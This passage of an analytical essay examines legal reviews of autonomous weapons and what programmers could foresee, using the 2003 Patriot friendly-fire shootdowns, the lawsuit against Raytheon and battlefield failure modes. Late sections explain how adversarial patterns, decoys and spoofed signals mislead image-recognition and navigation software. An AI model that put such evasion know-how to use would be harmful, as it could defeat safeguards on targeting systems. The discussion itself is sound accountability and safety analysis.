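Most weapon reviews have assessed the weapon itself and left the choice of target to soldiers. For an artillery shell, a reviewer needs to know the blast radius and how widely the shots scatter, while the officer directing the gun decides whether a building is a barracks or a school. Lawand accepts that commanders usually apply rules such as proportionality in the field, case by case, and asks reviewers to consider those rules only as far as the weapon's effects can be foreseen.

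The drone's software decides whether a vehicle is a tank, a judgement soldiers used to make, so the reviewer now has to assess how well the software makes it. This requires data on how often the software misidentifies tractors, ambulances and anything else the drone is likely to meet, in the conditions where it will be used, which can't be worked out from the weapon's blast radius.

McKee and Colclough list three main questions in an American review: whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The drone could pass all three, because soldiers can use it lawfully in at least one place, the desert. American lawyers also examine the planned use and any restrictions on it, so a good lawyer would still ask about ambulances, but the three questions don't require it.

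As a remedy, Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, proposes in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* that states add a "functional review" of only the software functions regulated by the law of targeting (distinction, proportionality and precautions). This review could come before the usual steps or, when new AI is added to an older weapon, after them. For the drone, it would cover the recogniser and leave out most of the navigation code. The proposal fits Sanders and Copeland's earlier view, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), that reviews should restrict a weapon's use wherever the weapon cannot predictably and reliably comply with the law. Of the published proposals, the functional review deals most directly with the task that has moved from soldier to machine.

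A functional review would still need a pass mark. Boothby expects states to treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree, and suggests that they set a threshold for each type of use in national policy. Testers could then measure a weapon against the threshold, and a reviewer would not have to invent a figure such as one search in a hundred. Boothby also demands that testers have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, and that they test for all of them. This is much less realistic, because no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. It would be more practical for reviewers to record which factors the testers tried, so that later readers can look for others.

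Rain Liivoja, a law professor, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* that governments in the UN's expert group agreed by consensus on a vaguer standard in 2023. They concluded that reviews of autonomous weapons should consider technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target, "as appropriate". A state could meet that standard with a very limited review. But the consensus included states that disagreed over how to define these weapons and whether a new treaty should regulate them.

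### When an update needs a new review

Lawand says a state should review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon or if new evidence emerges about its performance. National rules often don't require a new review for every modification. On the ICRC's blog, a Belgian officer explains that Belgium reviews a weapon it already owns when a modification, such as a new accessory, alters the weapon's function. In the US Army, a modification by soldiers invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

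Such rules are easier to apply to a rifle with a new sight than to a retrained network. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's sensors stop recognising them. The obvious response is to retrain the software, perhaps within hours. The intended use stays the same, since the weapon still attacks tanks. But the retrained network might now mistake any vehicle loaded with tyres, such as a recycling lorry, for a tank. The army cannot know whether the anticipated effects have changed substantially without testing the new version, so it has to do part of a review to find out whether it needs one.

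*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's software purchasing policy sets no clear triggers for detecting data drift, retraining a model or authorising it again, and that the relevant expectations are scattered across supplementary documents. It warns of "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks that change requires.

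McKee and Colclough worry more about delay, because the Army sends these reviews to one central office, which they think cannot keep up with a war like the one in Ukraine. They suggest three remedies:

- Legal advisers in combat units could write preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval.
- The central office could review the basic weapon, and lawyers in the theatre of war could then review changes to it.
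- A faster board at headquarters could put urgent cases first, with AI helping to sort them.

All three would speed up legal review, but a brigade's legal adviser with an hour and no test results can't tell whether the new network attacks recycling lorries. Theatre-level review is the most promising, provided the central office specifies in advance which changes local lawyers may approve and what evidence they must have. For example, an update could go to a lawyer whenever a test on stored pictures shows that the new network accepts a civilian vehicle the old one rejected, though this would miss any type of vehicle that wasn't in the pictures. Netta Goussac and Liivoja argue more broadly in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that armed forces now acquire some AI more as a service than as a finished product, so states need to fit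 reviews into a process of repeated changes.

Review is harder when a weapon learns after fielding, because the weapon can change during use without an engineer deciding to update it. Some lawyers propose periodic reviews of weapons in service. Article 36 requires a state to judge a weapon before using it, so each review would have to cover everything the weapon might learn before the next one. That is feasible only if programmers restrict the learning tightly. They might let the drone get better at hitting a moving vehicle, but not let it change which vehicles count as targets. If a thousand drones each learned from their own flights, the army would also have a thousand slightly different weapons to review. It would be much simpler to collect the data from those flights, retrain one network at home and review that.

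### What a review proves about a programmer

A condition in a review is evidence that somebody knew of a risk. If the drone's approval excludes farmland because the drone mistakes tractors for tanks, the reviewer knew of that error. The programmers probably knew too, since the reviewer is likely to have learned of it from their test results. They were reckless if they knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk, which would depend on what they did next. An engineer who reported the fault and saw it become a condition has a good defence if soldiers then ignore the condition.

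Some conditions on approval prove less than others. A reviewer with no test results from towns might routinely exclude towns from the approval of every new weapon. That condition shows only that nobody had tested the drone in a town. It is still a warning to any programmer whom the army later asks to prepare the drone for use in a town.

If a review approves a weapon without any relevant condition, that may show that people reasonably relied on it. Boothby says commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful within the stated limits. This is sensible because commanders cannot inspect the software, though they still have to judge each attack. Programmers have a weaker claim to rely on the review, because the reviewer relied on them for the facts. An engineer who left the raised loaders out of the report cannot use the resulting approval as a defence.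 If the engineer reported everything, they can reasonably trust the reviewer's answer on the law, but the approval doesn't improve the drone's ability to recognise tractors. If the engineer later discovers another fault, the approval doesn't cover it, and by Lawand's standard the state should review the drone again.

Secrecy makes both inferences less certain. States have no duty to publish their findings. When Lawand's guide appeared, most American reviews were unclassified and open to the public. But freedom of information laws usually exempt matters of national security, and an autonomous weapon's error rates are likely to fall under that exemption. A court that learns only that a state approved the drone cannot tell whether the approval had conditions. A programmer without clearance to read the conditions may not have known about them.

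Many states may have no review to disclose. By 2006, only six had given the ICRC the rules establishing their review procedures, and only two of the six expressly required the reviewer to keep permanent files. Liivoja (2024) says that only a handful of states appear to conduct reviews and that even fewer have published any. Some voluntary steps suggest improvement. Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, and France has issued instructions for its reviewers. An expert meeting in Sydney in 2023 produced 30 elements of possible good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a later meeting in Geneva, where governments presented their own methods.

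We can therefore infer little about what a programmer knows from the lack of a review. Article 36 binds the state, and an engineer in a country that never reviews weapons may know just as much about tractors as one in Australia. An approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because states interpret the law differently and one might approve a drone that another would reject.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, argues that national reviews are not enough to address concerns about autonomous weapons, although it welcomes efforts to improve reviews. Liivoja agrees that there were good reasons for such doubts, but points out that new rules would need reviews too. If states banned unpredictable weapons, for example, each country would have to check whether a given weapon was predictable. The two positions are compatible, since reviews are a poor substitute for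 agreed rules but those rules would have little effect without reviews.

The reviewer's dependence on the developer's data is a more serious problem for a court than missing or secret reviews, because it affects even a thorough review that the court can read in full. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies may hold extensive performance data on their weapons, but contracts and proprietary claims can keep states from seeing it. A state could run its own tests, but Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, observes that these take a lot of money and technical skill, and suggests that states share information to reduce the cost. Lawand tells buyers to get all the relevant data from the seller, but not to rely on the seller's view of the law. A reviewer who follows this advice could find the weapon lawful as the seller describes it and still not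 know whether that description is accurate.

Programmers therefore have a good deal of control over what the review reveals. Suppose the developers report only the overall error rate of 2 tractors in 100. The reviewer may find this tolerable in a district with few tractors and approve the drone for farmland. If the developers also send the pictures, the reviewer can spot the raised loaders and ask how many tractors will have them raised at harvest time.

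## What past use reveals: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The last of the four records on Bo's list is a weapon's service record, which is what people know of its behaviour in exercises and combat after it enters service. Developers have less influence over the evidence once soldiers start using a weapon. If a drone attacks a tractor, the burnt tractor is evidence of the attack, whatever the developer told the reviewer about raised loaders.

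The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is one of the best-documented cases. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the system had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch screens. The radar follows objects in the air, and the software joins each object's successive positions into a track. The software then compares the track with stored criteria for different kinds of target and displays a matching symbol, such as the one for a ballistic missile.

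The software also uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. Neither a missile nor an aircraft with a broken transponder replies.

Commanders decide how freely a battery may fire. The news agency UPI (2003) describes three settings. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only on a specific order or in self-defence. Even the strictest setting therefore lets a crew fire if the software shows a missile heading for the battery.

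Before firing, the operators should select the track, query it by IFF, look up the battalion's data on it and display its flight history. They can still abort after launch with a "hold fire" command, which makes the Patriot missile destroy itself in flight. The system only recommends targets when the crew approves each launch, but in automatic mode it can launch without an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The software classifies tracks in both modes, so a classification error that misleads a crew could also cause an automatic launch.

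### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery destroyed the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes how this happened.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

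The battery queried the track using an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 4 and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The battery could not query the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the missing codes may have made no difference.

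The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked wider information about nearby aircraft. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew fired. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

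*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a later study by the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. Even a minute was probably too short to use the radio relay, according to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident.

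The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, since some transponders will always fail.

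### The F/A-18 and the F-16

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), summarising US Central Command's findings, reports that one Patriot battery misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

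Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each battery misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile once in 1,000 observations. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in a million. If a shared fault, such as one in common software, causes the errors, both could be wrong almost once in 1,000. The soldiers seem to have treated the second report as independent confirmation.

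*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by the Texas television station CBS 11, adds details from anonymous Army sources. The operators could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. The system at a battery about 100 miles to the south then displayed the other F/A-18 as a missile too. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time, waited to look at the flight data, and did not fire.

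Nobody has publicly explained why the software classified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Stearns (2008), the federal judge in a later lawsuit, mentions that the Army attributed the battery's performance partly to an "electromagnetic anomaly". He also repeats evidence cited by Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that White's transponder may have been off. The same evidence indicates that a radar aircraft was correctly tracking him as friendly, so the coalition had information that could have saved him but did not get it to the soldiers who needed it.

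In a third incident, on 24 March, a Patriot locked its radar on a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the battery, without injuring anyone. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover. If so, this was the clearest case of autonomous operation of the three incidents. But the evidence for this is thin. The official summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says only that the pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy system.

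Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles. A rule against firing at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the software would have applied it only to tracks it had classified as aircraft. Coyle also suggested tighter firing rules for a system that can't tell aircraft from missiles, and those might have worked.

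### What people knew before the war

Years of exercises had shown that Patriots might attack friendly aircraft. UPI describes a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, in which the military simulated jamming of radio and IFF signals. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired" on them 50 per cent of the time. With IFF working again, they did so 6 per cent of the time. In August 1993, the military tested aircraft and air defence missiles together in crowded airspace. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, later called the level of simulated friendly fire unacceptably high.

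The Defense Science Board says that the poor performance of Mode 4 in Iraq had been "seen in many training exercises", and that it remained puzzled why the problem had never been properly fixed. An Army briefing written after the invasion and obtained by Government Executive also describes electronic identification as having "low reliability" and cites earlier exercises and tests in the region. Coyle told the magazine that joint tests had found communication problems in identifying friends and foes as far back as the early 1990s.

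Most of this evidence concerns IFF and communications. It made it foreseeable that a battery might fire at a friendly aircraft after getting no reply from it. It doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the software classifying an aircraft as a missile, which was also necessary for the 2003 shootdowns.

Hawley gives stronger evidence on that point. A series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in software upgrades, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked this. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

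Warnings also came in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs, reporting from a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, saw soldiers watching the symbol of an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

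By March 2003, people in the Army and at Raytheon could foresee the kind of failure that killed White. They knew much less about how often it would happen, and they could not have predicted which aircraft it would involve. The knowledge also did not reach everyone who needed it, as with the labeller and the integrator who never spoke. According to White's father, the Navy pilots received no warning that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

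### Which faults a programmer could have fixed

McCarthy examines the Tornado's loss at each level of the organisation, from the battery to the headquarters in Qatar. Together with the RAF findings, the thesis makes it possible to separate the software from everything else:

| Fault | Type | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| The missile criteria covered a descending Tornado | Software | Whoever set the criteria, or the battalion by ordering narrower ones |
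| The transponder failed without a warning | Aircraft equipment | The designers of the Tornado's IFF system |
| The battery had no data link and no Mode 1 codes | Equipment and supply | Army planners and battalion headquarters |
| The crew had learned to trust the software | Training | The Army |
| The rules allowed fire in self-defence on a wrong classification | Firing rules | Commanders |
| The approach route ignored the Patriot batteries | Airspace planning | Air and land headquarters |

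Only the first fault lay in the Patriot's software, and programmers did not fully control even that one. McCarthy notes that the crew could have typed in narrower criteria if battalion headquarters had told them to, so the programmers had allowed for the broad criteria being too broad in some places. But a setting that protects aircraft only if a busy crew changes it by hand is a weak safeguard. Before the invasion, someone who knew which missiles Iraq had could have prepared narrower criteria for every battery. The inquiry's summary does not identify who chose the original criteria, so we can't tell whether narrowing them was a job for Raytheon's programmers or for the Army.

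Programmers could also have made the system less likely to act on a brief misclassification. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so requiring a classification to persist for some time before the system acted on it might have saved the aircraft. The imaginary drone's ten-frame rule serves the same purpose.

In a simulation presented at a 1995 workshop and described by UPI, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected flight paths for between 30 and 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. If Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing, the likelihood of friendly fire fell by 86 per cent, and the number of hostile aircraft that got through didn't increase. This result doesn't transfer directly to 2003, because the simulation concerned aircraft, and a crew that believes a missile is a minute away can't wait that long. A shorter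 delay might have saved the Tornado, but Patriot's designers would have had to show that it still left time to stop a real missile.

The display was simpler to fix. If Riggs's sources are right, the crew could have pressed one button to see the data that would have exposed the error about White's aircraft. The software could have shown the target's speed beside the missile symbol, or warned the crew that fired on the Tornado that Mode 1 codes were missing. Bo doubts that such interface decisions are among programmers' duties, but in the Patriot's case they may have mattered as much as the classification software, because a crew with a minute to decide will rely on whatever is already on the screen.

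The crews approved these attacks, but Hawley warns against blaming them too much for not checking more, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army general who asked for Hawley's study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Over the years, the Army had added automation until the operators' main job was to supervise the machine, without changing their training to match. The Defense Science Board recommends more operator control, and says this would require changes to software, displays and training together.

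The programmers' control over the risk depends on more than what they could have fixed. Information about the errors was available, at least from the tests, and a company that writes classification software presumably has some duty to correct its known errors. But the Army was the customer and had a say in what went into each upgrade. The public evidence doesn't show whether any engineer asked for a fix and was overruled, or whether nobody asked.

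### Four thousand friends for each enemy

The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit the war in Iraq. In 30 days of fighting, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1.

Suppose a recogniser catches 99 per cent of enemy missiles and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft. These rates are illustrative, and the Patriot's real ones are secret. The table shows the expected number of alarms for each enemy missile:

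| Setting | Friendly aircraft per missile | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Iraq in 2003 | 4,000 | 0.99 | 4 | about 20% |

A crew that trusts every alarm is almost always right in a heavy attack, but with the same software it would have been wrong about four times out of five in Iraq. The advice to trust the system could therefore have suited the war the designers expected and still been disastrous in Iraq.

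Reducing false alarms enough would be hard. For 99 in 100 alarms to be true at a ratio of 4,000 to 1, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about 1 friendly aircraft in 400,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.2 million independent trials without a false alarm to show that it met this limit.

The Patriot's rate of friendly shootdowns is very different when measured per flight than when measured per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, which seems safe. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. The rate per engagement is more useful to a soldier deciding whether to trust an alarm, though a pilot deciding whether to take off would be better guided by the rate per flight.

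Neither figure measures the recogniser alone, because crews ignored some of its alarms. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, although many corresponded to no object. The day after White's death, one battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once, and its officers did not trust the system enough to fire.

The Board also points out that very rare failures become likely when there are enough opportunities for them. The coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. With an error rate of one in a million, we would expect about 2.5 errors, and the chance of at least one would be over 90 per cent. Most flights surely passed only some of the batteries, but a battery could also observe the same flight more than once.

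Planners who expected more than a thousand flights a day could have done this calculation before the war. Programmers could have supplied an error rate, but they may not have known how many aircraft would be flying. As with the drone and the trucks, someone had to combine the error rate with the number of flights.

### The widow's suit against Raytheon

Akiko White, Nathan White's widow, sued Raytheon in a federal court in Massachusetts on behalf of his estate and their three children. Her claims included negligent design and manufacture. She alleged that a malfunction had made the Patriot mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, and that this had happened often enough for Raytheon to know about it before her husband died.

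Raytheon first argued that the case involved the Army's decision to deploy the Patriot, a political question that courts should not judge. Judge Stearns rejected this argument in December 2007. Both sides then sought evidence, including Army officers' testimony and the investigation's reports. In September 2008, the Secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if its disclosure would endanger national security. The claim covered the Patriot's IFF and classification software, as well as the battery's rules of engagement and orders.

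Raytheon said the Army had known the limits of the Patriot's target identification, accepted them and deployed the system anyway. It also said the Army had concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedures. Raytheon did not argue that the error had been unforeseeable, and the two sides largely agreed that somebody had foreseen this kind of failure. They disagreed about who was responsible for it.

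This argument fits a rule of American law called the government contractor defence. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that foresees a danger can meet the third condition by disclosing it, and need not disclose a danger the government already knows about. The defence therefore gives companies a good reason to report faults, but a much weaker reason to fix those the government has accepted.

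Stearns dismissed the case on 17 December 2008. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But Raytheon needed the specifications, the test history and the Army's rules to defend itself. All of these were secret, and he saw no practical way to give the company a fair trial without them.

The dismissal was fair to Raytheon, since a jury would have heard only half of the evidence, but it meant that no court examined what the developers knew. The case shows how hard it is to test developers' foresight in court when the development and test records are secret, even if there is enough public evidence to start a lawsuit. It was dismissed even though it was a civil case against a company, in which a plaintiff needs to prove less than a prosecutor does in a criminal trial. The six-page summary of the RAF inquiry, whose members had access to the wreckage and witness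 statements, reveals far more about the cause of a Patriot accident than the lawsuit did.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences fired by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The cause was under investigation, and Central Command did not identify the weapon.

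Commentators were quicker to reach conclusions. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared within days and said a Patriot was generally suspected. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, though the defence publication Janes said there was no corroboration for the claim that a single F/A-18 was responsible. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, we can learn little about the Patriot's software from the incident.

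Official findings support only a limited comparison between the 2026 incident and the shootdowns of 2003. In both wars, allied forces destroyed friendly aircraft while on guard against missiles. But in 2026 enemy aircraft were also attacking, so nobody could have assumed that every aircraft in the sky was friendly, as Coyle did about Iraq. The 2026 incident was friendly fire, but it can't yet count as evidence about autonomous weapons.

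### What a service record leaves out

Combat produces few data points. If the 11 engagements, two of them wrongful, were a random sample, the long-run rate of wrongful engagements could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent. One could therefore tell from the record that the Patriot had a problem, but not how large it was.

Armed forces also keep much of the record secret. Central Command took 20 months to release a summary of White's death, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The Pentagon announced in December 2026 that it would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so future researchers will have to search for both terms (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

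Near misses can easily go unrecorded because they leave no wreckage to explain. They also give warning with the least harm, and there are probably more of them than shootdowns. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* discusses a near miss in December 2024 that attracted attention alongside a loss, the cruiser's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. In 2003, the Patriot battalion in Riggs's report could not have documented its near misses properly, because none of its electronic data recorders worked. Requiring working recorders and sending their data to the developers would help them foresee failures more than most other changes to the service record would.

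A weapon's good record can also mislead. The Patriot did not fire on any allied aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War, but UPI notes that it was reportedly on "weapons hold". That record was little evidence of how it would behave under looser rules. The Army also claimed at first that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. It later reduced the claim to 24 warheads, and the director of a congressional study told the Los Angeles Times that the best evidence supported between zero and four. Hawley thinks this apparent success encouraged the Army's culture of trusting the system without question, so the inflated record may have contributed to the deaths in 2003.

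Finally, the software changes, so the Patriot's failure rate in 2003 doesn't carry over to later versions, but the type of failure may. The same is true of test results. The Army developed a major software upgrade to correct many of the problems from Iraq and tested it in 2006. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The programmers of that version and the officials who requested its release could hardly have called the risk unforeseeable. In their request, the officials mostly ignored the operators' errors and poor training that the test had revealed.

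## How battlefield conditions limit foresight

Years of exercises had shown the Army that Patriots might attack friendly aircraft. Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will also fail without such warning. They work as intended only if the data they collect are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used to build and test them. In war, a wall may hide half of a vehicle while smoke blurs the other half. The enemy may send false signals, and the surroundings may look nothing like the test range.

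### Certain to happen, impossible to name

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) concludes that testing may not be able to check a complex system against every problem it might meet in a complex environment. Some faults may therefore go undetected until the weapon is used in battle.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) gives a second reason, drawn from the study of disasters such as Chernobyl. Accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part immediately affects the next. Suppose one rule makes the imaginary drone fly home when its radio link drops, and another makes it find home by satellite navigation. Both rules pass their tests, but then an enemy jams the radio while sending false satellite signals,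 and the drone, following both rules, flies to a village it has never been near. Extra safeguards don't always help, because each one adds complexity.

"Inevitable" is true only of weapons that armed forces use often enough for rare failures to turn up, as they did with the Patriot.

"Impossible to anticipate" is harder to assess, because Holland Michel's claim covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A fire insurer, by contrast, doesn't know which houses will burn but does know that the danger is fire. Even when the kind of failure is unknown, testers can sometimes estimate how often such surprises will happen, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good built on an idea of Alan Turing's. They sort their encounters into types and count the types that came up exactly once. That count, divided by the total number of encounters, estimates the chance that the next encounter will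 be of a type the tests never included.

Suppose a drone's testers record 1,000 encounters, and 30 types of scene appear only once. The chance that a new encounter will be of a type they haven't seen is then about 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. If the drone makes a serious mistake in a tenth of unseen scenes, it will make about 3 such mistakes in every 1,000 encounters in service, and the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent. The programmers therefore have good reason to expect a serious mistake, even though they can't say what it will be.

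Spazian and colleagues describe the resulting paradox. People may not be able to be held responsible for a harm they could not specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. An estimate like the one above makes that basis more concrete, but it assumes that encounters in service come from the same mixture as the tests, and an enemy has good reason to change that mixture.

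### How war changes a sensor's data

Battlefield conditions can cause errors even when the enemy does not intend it. In Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, Holland Michel says that a speck of dust on a sensor might, in a particular light, make an algorithm classify a civilian object as a military one. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that registers the heat of several radiators close together as people.

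Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, which can cut a drone off from its operator or from navigation satellites. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how Russian jamming in Ukraine reduced the range of the X2, an older drone from the American manufacturer Skydio, and broke its connections. The X2 used fixed frequencies because its design followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were places like Iraq and Afghanistan. Skydio says it had warned of this problem, so people foresaw the failure, and the fault lay in requirements written for those earlier battlefields.

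A drone can detect that jamming has made it lose its position. Spoofing, or sending false signals, is harder to notice because the receiver still calculates a plausible position, and the drone may have no indication that this position is wrong.

Disguises and decoys long predate autonomous weapons, and both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but also reports that AI software counters them. These findings are compatible because a network that has learned to reject known decoys may still mistake a new one for a real target.

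An enemy can also change an object's appearance in ways that mislead software but not people. *Popular Science* describes researchers who stuck tape on a 35 mph speed sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. The title of Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini's *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022) refers to a laboratory experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a bus too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition network then classified it as an ostrich. Amoroso and colleagues note that until recently hardly anyone took the possibility of such attacks on autonomous weapons seriously.

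Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose that, in a simplified network, a tiny change to any one of an image's 307,200 pixels can raise the confidence score by a millionth. If someone changes every pixel in the direction that raises the score, the total increase is about 0.3, enough to take a truck from 0.60 to the drone's firing threshold of 0.90. On a battlefield, the enemy can't edit the camera's pixels and has to use paint or labels that work from different distances and angles. This is much harder but can be done, as with the tape on the speed sign.

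All these changes, along with new seasons, vehicles and uniforms, gradually cause data drift. *Law in Action* notes that a weapon trained on Russian uniforms will be less reliable against Chinese ones. Drift is faster when an opponent can see what the weapon attacks and adapt.

Nobody can foresee the particular instance of any of these failures at the design stage, but people can often foresee the kind and sometimes the rate:

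| Change | Is the kind foreseeable? | Is the rate foreseeable? | What programmers can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, dust and damage | Yes | Roughly, from tests and a forecast of conditions | Test with dirty and cracked lenses |
| Jamming | Yes | Only against known jammers in a known area | Decide what the drone does without a link, and add navigation by camera |
| False signals | Yes | No | Compare the satellite position with the camera and motion sensors |
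| Disguises and decoys | In general, but not each disguise | No | Train on known decoys and add a second type of sensor |
| Altered images | In general, but not each pattern | No | Train on altered images and add a second type of sensor |
| Data drift | Seasons yes, new tactics often not | Only by measuring it in service | Compare new sensor data with the training data |

Programmers cannot foresee how often a fault will occur when the enemy can choose to trigger it. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes a drone ignore a tank, and by chance 1 tank in 10,000 has a similar pattern. Testers would rightly treat the fault as negligible. Once the enemy discovers the pattern, however, it may paint it on every tank within a month. Against a deliberate opponent, programmers therefore learn more from the error rate in the worst condition they can create than from an average over all conditions.

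### Eight Marines and a robot

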